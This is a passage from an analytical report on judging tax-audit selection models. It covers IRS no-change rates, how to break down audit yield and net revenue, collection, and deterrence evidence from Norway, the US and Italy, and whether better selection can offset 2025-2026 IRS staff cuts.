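The 92% no-change rate could fall a lot once the 43 open audits close. If all of them end in an adjustment, the rate will be 42% (33 of 79). If they end without a change as often as other partnership audits, it will be about 67%, and if none finds anything, it will be 96%. For the rate to match the 47% average, no more than 4 of the 43 can end without a change. The final rate will probably be well below 92%, but the model is unlikely to look good by this measure.

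IRS managers say that audits which find nothing tend to close sooner, so early results overstate the no-change rate. The corporate audits in TIGTA's 2020 report fit this pattern. Among those that closed in fiscal 2015 to 2018, the no-change rate was 32% for returns scored before June 2013, 49% for returns scored from then until the end of 2015, and 53% for returns scored later. Many of the quick no-change audits of the earliest group had closed before fiscal 2015, so they weren't counted. The newer formulas may also have been worse, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

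The difference in working hours, however, was small. Corporate audits took at least 200 hours in 44% of the cases that ended without a change and 51% of those in which the company agreed to an adjustment. A finding can also keep a case open for months of negotiation and appeals without adding many hours.

The 47% is also an imperfect baseline. It covers partnerships of every size, while the 82 partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion. The 47% too may change as open audits close. A random sample of the 1,617 large partnerships would give a proper comparison, but the IRS hasn't drawn one. The IRS has started reviewing some returns that the model rated as free of risk, which could reveal errors the model misses.

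Audits could also have a high yield despite a high no-change rate. TIGTA cites a study with IRS participation that found average adjustments in complex partnership audits were eight times those in large corporate audits. The study also estimated a return of $20 for every dollar spent. A few successes among the 43 open cases could therefore cover the cost of all 82 audits. TIGTA's report gives no dollar results for the closed cases.

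A "no change" result also doesn't prove that a partnership reported everything correctly. Large partnerships can own one another through many layers, with thousands of partners at the end, and examiners struggle to trace transactions to the person who owes the tax. The IRS found that some examiners had consulted specialists late or not at all, so it now brings specialists in before the audit begins. The no-change rate would be the same whether the model selected real evasion that examiners couldn't trace, which would require better auditing, or returns that were merely unusual, which would require a better model.

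### Tracing a low yield to its cause

An authority can narrow down the cause by breaking the result into four parts:

yield per selected return = share worked × share understated × share of those found × average amount found

Suppose 30% of randomly selected returns are understated. Staff audit 80% of the selected returns and find 80% of the understatements in them, which average €5,000. The yield is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × €5,000, or €960 per selected return. A model doubles the share understated to 60%, but staff dislike its list and audit only 40% of it. With the same detection rate and average understatement, its yield is also €960. The model's lift is therefore 1 across all selected returns, although it would appear to be 2 if only completed audits were counted.

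Both figures are correct, and the authority needs both because the first measures how well the model selects and the second measures what its list produces in practice. The authority's loss also depends on what staff do instead. In Senegal, inspectors carried out many audits outside the programme. The more money those audits found, the more the evasion missing from the score's list overstates the country's loss.

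Sometimes an agency audits none of the returns it selects. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained unexplained discrepancies. It received no reply from 163 and rejected the replies of another 182. Those 345 returns looked like good candidates for audit, but two sets of reviewers had checked the replies one after the other, and by April 2024 the IRS had too little time and staff left, so it audited none of the partnerships on the basis of the letters. The yield was zero because there were no audits, so it can't be used to judge how well the discrepancies predicted unpaid tax.

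Each cause leaves different evidence:

| Cause | Where it may have lowered results | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Senegalese firms without outside records | Compare hit rates for returns with and without those records |
| Stale training | IRS corporate formulas | Score recent audits and see whether the ranking still holds |
| Wrong target | Anomaly models; small firms in Senegal | Compare both hits and money with random audits |
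| Evasion that auditors miss | Large partnerships | Have specialists repeat a sample of no-change audits |
| Cases not worked | Senegal; the IRS's partnership letters | Follow every selected return, including those nobody opens |

The Senegal results give good evidence that poor data and unworked cases were causes, because the researchers could compare firms with and without outside records and follow each case from selection to outcome. The causes are more speculative for the IRS models. TIGTA documented the age of the training data, for example, but nobody has measured how much newer data would have improved the ranking.

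Audit results can also misrepresent a model's accuracy when staff don't audit every case it selects. The model will seem better than it is if they skip the cases that look weakest, and worse if they skip the most complicated ones, which may conceal the most tax. An authority can find out which has happened by requiring staff to audit a random sample of the skipped cases. In Senegal, the Director General signed instructions telling inspectors to work through their cases in the assigned order, but the researchers couldn't ensure that inspectors followed them.

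## From tax detected to net revenue

An audit that detects a lot of unpaid tax can still lose money. The taxpayer may never pay, or may report less tax in later years, and the authority has to pay for both the audit and the model. Over a year,

net revenue = tax detected × share collected + later changes in tax reported − cost of audits − cost of the model

Suppose an authority does 1,000 audits a year at €1,700 each and is choosing between two models, either of which would cost €200,000 a year. These invented figures are averages per audit:

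| | Lottery | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax detected | €1,500 | €6,000 | €4,500 |
| Share collected | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Tax collected | €1,050 | €3,000 | €3,150 |
| Later changes in tax reported | +€300 | −€200 | +€1,500 |
| Cost of the audit | €1,700 | €1,700 | €1,700 |
| Cost of the model | €0 | €200 | €200 |
| Net revenue | −€350 | €900 | €2,750 |

Model A detects a third more tax, but Model B brings in three times as much net revenue.

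The lottery loses money here, so a model can do better and still not cover the cost of its audits. A third model that detected €2,000 per audit, with the same collection rate and later changes as the lottery, would have a lift of 1.3 and lose €200 per audit. If the law requires 1,000 audits, that model is worth using because it loses less than the lottery. If the authority can do fewer audits and cares only about revenue, it should do none of these audits.

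### How much of the bill people pay

A taxpayer who disagrees with an audit can appeal. The appeal may reduce the bill, and it delays payment even if the tax authority wins. Taxgirl reports that the IRS attributed $5.1 billion of revenue to appeals and $7.1 billion to examinations in fiscal 2023.

Other taxpayers can't pay. A builder who hid income for five years may have spent it, and a company with few assets may close, leaving the authority to share what remains with banks and suppliers. Delay makes nonpayment more likely and reduces the value of whatever is collected. At 4% interest, €10,000 paid in five years is worth about €8,200 today.

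The largest bills may be the hardest to collect. Taxpayers have the most to gain from disputing them and can often afford good lawyers, and the bills are more likely to exceed what the taxpayer owns. A few such bills can make up most of the total owed. Suppose nine taxpayers owe €1,000 each and pay 90% of it, while a tenth owes €100,000 and pays 10%. The average of the ten payment rates is 82%, but the authority collects only 17% of the money owed, and the equation should use this second figure.

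A model that predicts detected tax more accurately won't necessarily raise the share of that tax that is collected, and may lower it by finding more large debts that may never be paid. In the Italian simulation, choosing audits by predicted detected evasion raised detection much more than recovery. An authority can train the model on payments instead, but payments arrive years after the audit, so the training data will be older. Such a model may also learn to select people who pay readily over people who hide their assets, which would reward hiding them.

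Collection also depends on work unrelated to audit selection. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that the IRS sent about 3.2 million automated collection notices to individuals in 2025, after sending none in fiscal 2023. Its collection revenue rose 17% between those two fiscal years, mainly because the notices had resumed. An authority that introduces a model alongside a change like this could easily credit the model with the extra money.

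### What people report after an audit

An audit can also change what the taxpayer reports in later years, an effect economists call specific deterrence. Someone who has had a claim rejected may stop making it. But some people report less afterwards, perhaps because they think a second audit is unlikely so soon after the first. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who shelter in a fresh crater because they expect the next shell to land elsewhere.

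The best evidence on how this varies with risk scores comes from Norway. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) studied wage earners and people on benefits or pensions who had claimed large deductions that banks, charities and others had not already reported. For tax year 2013, Norway's tax administration audited a random sample of 15,000 people from such a group. It used the results to train a model that predicts, from about 50 characteristics, how likely the administration is to reject part of a claim. For 2014, it audited about 6,500 people whose risk scores were above a cutoff.

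The researchers compared people in the random sample with the rest of the group, and people just above the 2014 cutoff with people just below it. These comparisons matter because large claims tend to shrink even without an audit. The group's average claim was 49,091 kroner in 2013, and people outside the random sample claimed an average of 36,267 kroner a year later. In a before-and-after comparison, most of that fall would have looked like an effect of the audits.

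The random audits reduced claims by 2,135 kroner in the first year and 2,051 kroner in the second. Near the 2014 cutoff, audits reduced the next year's claims by 10,858 kroner, about five times as much, mainly because the administration rejected far more of the high-risk claims. Relative to the amount rejected, the response was almost the same. People cut the next year's claims by 47% of that amount after the random audits and by 45% after the high-risk ones.

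Løyland and colleagues used the random audits to estimate how much tax an audit brings in at each risk score. Splitting their totals gives these amounts in kroner:

| Risk score | Tax from the audit | Extra tax over the next two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 147 | 366 | 512 |
| 0.4 | 1,124 | 1,007 | 2,131 |
| 0.6 | 2,100 | 1,795 | 3,895 |
| 0.8 | 3,076 | 2,633 | 5,709 |

An audit cost about 1,330 kroner, so audits paid for themselves down to a score between 0.2 and 0.4. In the paper's regression, the break-even score is about 0.31, or about 0.44 without the later changes. The administration's cutoff was at least 0.82. Lowering it to 0.64 would have meant auditing 12% of the group, about 30,000 people, and each of those audits would still have brought in roughly three times its cost.

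This is strong evidence that the cutoff was too high to maximise revenue, though the exact break-even point is less certain. The cost includes only examiners' wages, at three audits a day, and might rise if the administration had to hire and train many more staff. But the revenue estimate counts only two years of later returns, so it may be too low.

In Norway, better prediction raised both the immediate yield and the later changes, so a model trained on immediate yield would also have ranked people well by total revenue. That may not hold when an authority uses several kinds of audit.

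### When a letter backfires

Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, compared face-to-face and mail audits of self-employed Americans. Their sample for tax year 2014 contained over 3,000 people who had a face-to-face audit, almost 14,000 who had a mail audit and 360,000 who had neither. They reweighted the unaudited group to match the audited groups on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's risk score, and then compared how each group's reported tax changed over time.

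| | Audit began before the next return | Audit began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | +$2,500 a year (42%) | +$1,600 (21%) |
| Mail | −$71, then −$127 (3% and 6%) | +$1,294 (26%) |

The first column covers two years of later returns, but the second covers only one because the taxpayers in it had already filed their next return when the audit began.

Early mail audits made people report slightly less tax, and about half of all mail audits are early. The researchers don't know why this happened. The impersonality of mail audits doesn't explain it, because late mail audits are just as impersonal and raised reported tax a lot. Differences in the issues under audit didn't explain the gap either. The audits weren't random, so people who got early letters may have differed from the others in ways the data don't show, but the pattern was similar for every audit year from 2010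 to 2014.

These effects are large enough to change which model is best. Suppose one model leads to early letters that collect $1,500 each, and another to late letters that collect $1,000 each. When the later changes are included, the first model's audits bring in about $1,300 each and the second's about $2,300. The authority might do even better by using the first model and sending its letters later.

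A higher hit rate may also increase the tax people report later. Løyland and colleagues cite research by Gemmell and Ratto on random audits, which found that people reported more tax after an audit that caught them but less after one that found nothing. If that is right, each audit that finds nothing also costs the authority some future tax.

### Predicting who will change

An authority could train a model to predict the later change itself. Rabasco and Battiston (2023), in *Predicting the Deterrence Effect of Tax Audits*, tried this with 2,935 audits of Italian sole proprietors and self-employed people. Their models predicted whether a person's declared income would rise or fall in the return after the audit. The best model, a random forest, scored 0.60 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50.

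Audited people who the forest predicted would declare more raised their declared income by €14,461 on average. The other audited people reduced theirs by €15,431, and the average across both groups fell by €205. Unaudited people with the same prediction as the first group raised their declared income by only €1,505, so the researchers argue that the audits caused most of the difference.

The €14,461 is probably much too high. If the forest is right about 60% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the size of the change, the typical change would have to be about €72,000, up or down, to produce that average. These taxpayers declared only €18,304 on average before the audit. The forest may have identified the largest changes unusually well, but the same pattern would appear if the researchers had applied it to the audits they trained it on. Another method with almost the same score selected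 people whose income rose by only €6,460.

Rabasco and Battiston point out that an audit can seriously harm a small business through fines, legal costs or the work of responding. Even if a model correctly predicts that a business will declare less income after an audit, the drop may therefore mean that the business is earning less. An authority that wants to use such a model should first test it with random audits, as Norway could.

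### People who never have an audit

Most of the tax that audits protect may come from people who never have one but pay because they might. This is general deterrence, and it depends on what taxpayers believe about their chances. Caspi and colleagues model those beliefs by assuming that taxpayers know the selection rule but not what the authority knows about them:

perceived risk = sum over possible signals of (chance that the authority has the signal × audit rate for that signal)

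A landlord might think there is a 50% chance that the authority has seen the tenant's payments. If the authority audits 10% of landlords whose payments it has seen and 2% of the rest, the landlord's perceived risk of audit is 6%. Raising the 10% rate to 14% raises the perceived risk to 8%, even for landlords whose payments the authority never saw.

Small changes in behaviour matter because so many taxpayers can make them. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 returns with an average adjustment of €500, a 1% fall in unpaid tax is worth €5 million. That is nearly as much as the authority would gain by raising its model's correlation with the adjustments from 0.3 to 0.4.

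An authority can also lose revenue when its choices are easy to predict, because many taxpayers can learn to stay below the cutoff, and people in groups that the model never selects can hide more income without any risk. Rabasco and Battiston warn that ranking taxpayers purely by the expected rise in declared income would send every audit to the largest businesses and make selection very predictable.

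Norway's rule was hard to exploit because the minimum claim for entering the group was secret, the score combined many characteristics, and the cutoff depended on how many audits staff could do that year. Løyland and colleagues found no sign of people bunching just below the cutoff. The Italian businesses that matched their declared revenue to the tax agency's estimate had a much easier target.

Better prediction therefore has an uncertain effect on general deterrence. It makes evasion riskier for people the model can identify and safer for everyone else. None of these studies measured the total effect, and comparing audited and unaudited people can't reveal it, because a change in the general risk affects both groups.

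### Average audits and marginal audits

Because the last audits on a ranked list find less tax than the average audit, an authority can make money on its audits overall and still lose money on these marginal ones. A marginal audit can also cost less than the average one, because the average includes a share of buildings, computers and managers, and one more audit may add little to those. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) studied this using a 40% fall in US audits between tax years 2010 and 2014. It found that marginal audits brought in about as much as average ones and cost less, so each dollar saved by cutting them lost more revenue than the average audit raised per dollar of cost.

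They also estimated that an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. Those figures include tax collected later, which they estimated at three or more times the amount the audit itself raises. In Black and colleagues' simulation, ranking returns by tax found per dollar of cost favoured auditing low earners, partly because the ranking left out later tax and the limits of mail audits.

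Beer and colleagues cite estimates from the same research that a face-to-face audit costs the IRS $6,418 on average and a mail audit $564. Together with their own results, these estimates suggest that an early face-to-face audit of a self-employed person recovers about $5,000 of its cost from the next two years' returns, so it would need to collect only about $1,400 to pay for itself. An early mail audit would need to collect about $760, which is more than its cost, while a late mail audit would pay for itself even if it collected nothing. These figures are rough because the costs are averages for all individual taxpayers.

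### The cost to people who owe nothing

An audit also takes up the taxpayer's time, causes worry and sometimes requires paying an adviser. A delayed refund can be expensive for someone with little money. A family that waits six months for a €5,000 refund and borrows the same amount at 20% a year pays €500 in interest. If it also spends ten hours on the audit, valued at €25 each, and €250 on an adviser, the total cost is €1,000, even if the return was correct.

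None of this appears in the authority's accounts, but Caspi and colleagues count it in their measure of value. Løyland and colleagues also discuss such costs, and point out that it is reasonable to include the costs to non-compliant people too when their errors come from confusion.

These burdens raise the accuracy a model needs. Let R be what the authority gains from auditing an understated return, including later changes, k the cost of the audit, and h the burden on a taxpayer whose return is correct. If p is the probability that the return is understated, the audit is worthwhile when pR is at least k + (1 − p)h, which means

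p ≥ (k + h) / (R + h)

With R at €3,500 and k at €700, an authority that ignores the burden should audit any return with at least a 20% chance of an understatement. Counting the €1,000 burden raises that minimum to 38%. In a pool with a base rate of 10%, every audited return must then be at least 3.8 times as likely as the average return to contain an understatement, instead of at least twice as likely.

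An authority can reduce h by approving claims without contacting the taxpayer. Staff in Norway's audits often had enough information to do this, and those taxpayers never knew about the audit.

The other terms can raise the required accuracy further. In the example with 1,000,000 returns and 10,000 audits, a model costing €1 million a year needed a correlation of only about 0.02 to beat random selection. The next table adds one term at a time and compares the model with doing no audits.

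| What the authority counts | Break-even correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, and audits at €1,700 each | 0.24 |
| Also: taxpayers pay only half of the detected tax | 0.58 |
| Also: €500 of later tax per audit | 0.39 |
| Also: a burden on taxpayers of €500 per audit | 0.58 |

The threshold of 0.02 is right when the authority will do the 10,000 audits anyway, because the audits then cost the same under either method. The higher thresholds apply when the authority is deciding whether to audit at all. They assume normally distributed adjustments, so real thresholds could be quite different. Even so, the cost of the audits usually matters far more than the cost of the model.

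### Can better selection replace lost auditors?

IRS audits brought in $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, down from $10 billion the year before. By January 2026 the agency had 17,517 examination and collection staff, 36% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. About a third of its revenue agents, who examine financial records, left in the year to January 2026, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*.

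In October 2026 the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, was promoting an "AI-first IRS". The agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount had hardly changed (Heckman, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, 2026). Earlier in the year, the IRS had proposed cutting almost 4,000 more staff and using technology to make up the difference (Government Executive, *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000*, 2026).

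If the number of audits falls, the yield per audit has to rise by a larger percentage to keep the total yield the same. With half as many audits, each must bring in twice as much. Published figures differ on how far new audits of individuals fell in fiscal 2025. TIGTA reports a fall of 30%, but its rounded counts, 387,000 and 307,000, imply 21%. According to the personal-finance site Money (2026), the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, counted a fall from 335,000 to 205,000, or 39%.

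The last column applies these falls to the example with 1,000,000 returns, starting from 10,000 audits and a correlation of 0.30. It takes into account that an authority can be more selective when it does fewer audits.

| Fall in audits | Rise needed in yield per audit | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 26% | 0.39 |
| 30% | 43% | 0.45 |
| 39% | 63% | 0.52 |

For the middle estimate, R-squared would have to rise from 0.09 to 0.20. That is a big improvement for a model that already works, but it may be possible. In the Italian simulation, replacing a tenth of the audits raised recovered evasion by 29%, which would offset a 22% fall in audits. Nobody has shown a gain of that size at the IRS, whose existing selection may leave more or less room for improvement than Italy's did.

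Replacing the lost $3.5 billion would take a 54% increase on the remaining $6.5 billion. Spending less on staff reduces the gain needed to keep net revenue unchanged. Taxgirl gives estimated enforcement spending of $5.1 billion for fiscal 2026, down from $7.2 billion. If the whole $2.1 billion saving came from audits, selection would have to recover only $1.4 billion, an increase of 22%.

But losing audits also means losing the later tax they produce. If each dollar from an audit leads to another 86 cents later, as it does in Norway at a risk score of 0.8, the required increase is 36%. If it leads to three dollars, as Boning and colleagues estimate, the increase is 46%. These calculations are rough because the saving also covers collection staff, the years don't match, and much of the 2025 revenue came from audits that began earlier.

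That delay also means the full effect of the staff cuts has yet to appear. The early evidence from fiscal 2026 doesn't show whether selection has improved, either. Bisignano told senators in April that enforcement revenue was up 12%, with about $2 billion from the top five cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). But most enforcement revenue comes from collecting known debts, and a few large cases are weak evidence of how well a model ranks everyone else.

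Experience may be harder to replace than headcount. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, reports that in November 2026 TIGTA described IRS headcount as consistent with historical levels but noted that many experienced employees had left. If new examiners find 20% less in the same returns, the yield from selection has to rise by another 25% to make up for it.

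Taxpayers' reaction to the cuts could matter more than either problem. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, forecast that laying off about 18,000 IRS employees would cost the government a net $159 billion over ten years, according to Accounting Today's *IRS lost 31% of auditors in DOGE downsizing*. The estimate rose to as much as $1.6 trillion if many people responded by paying less tax.
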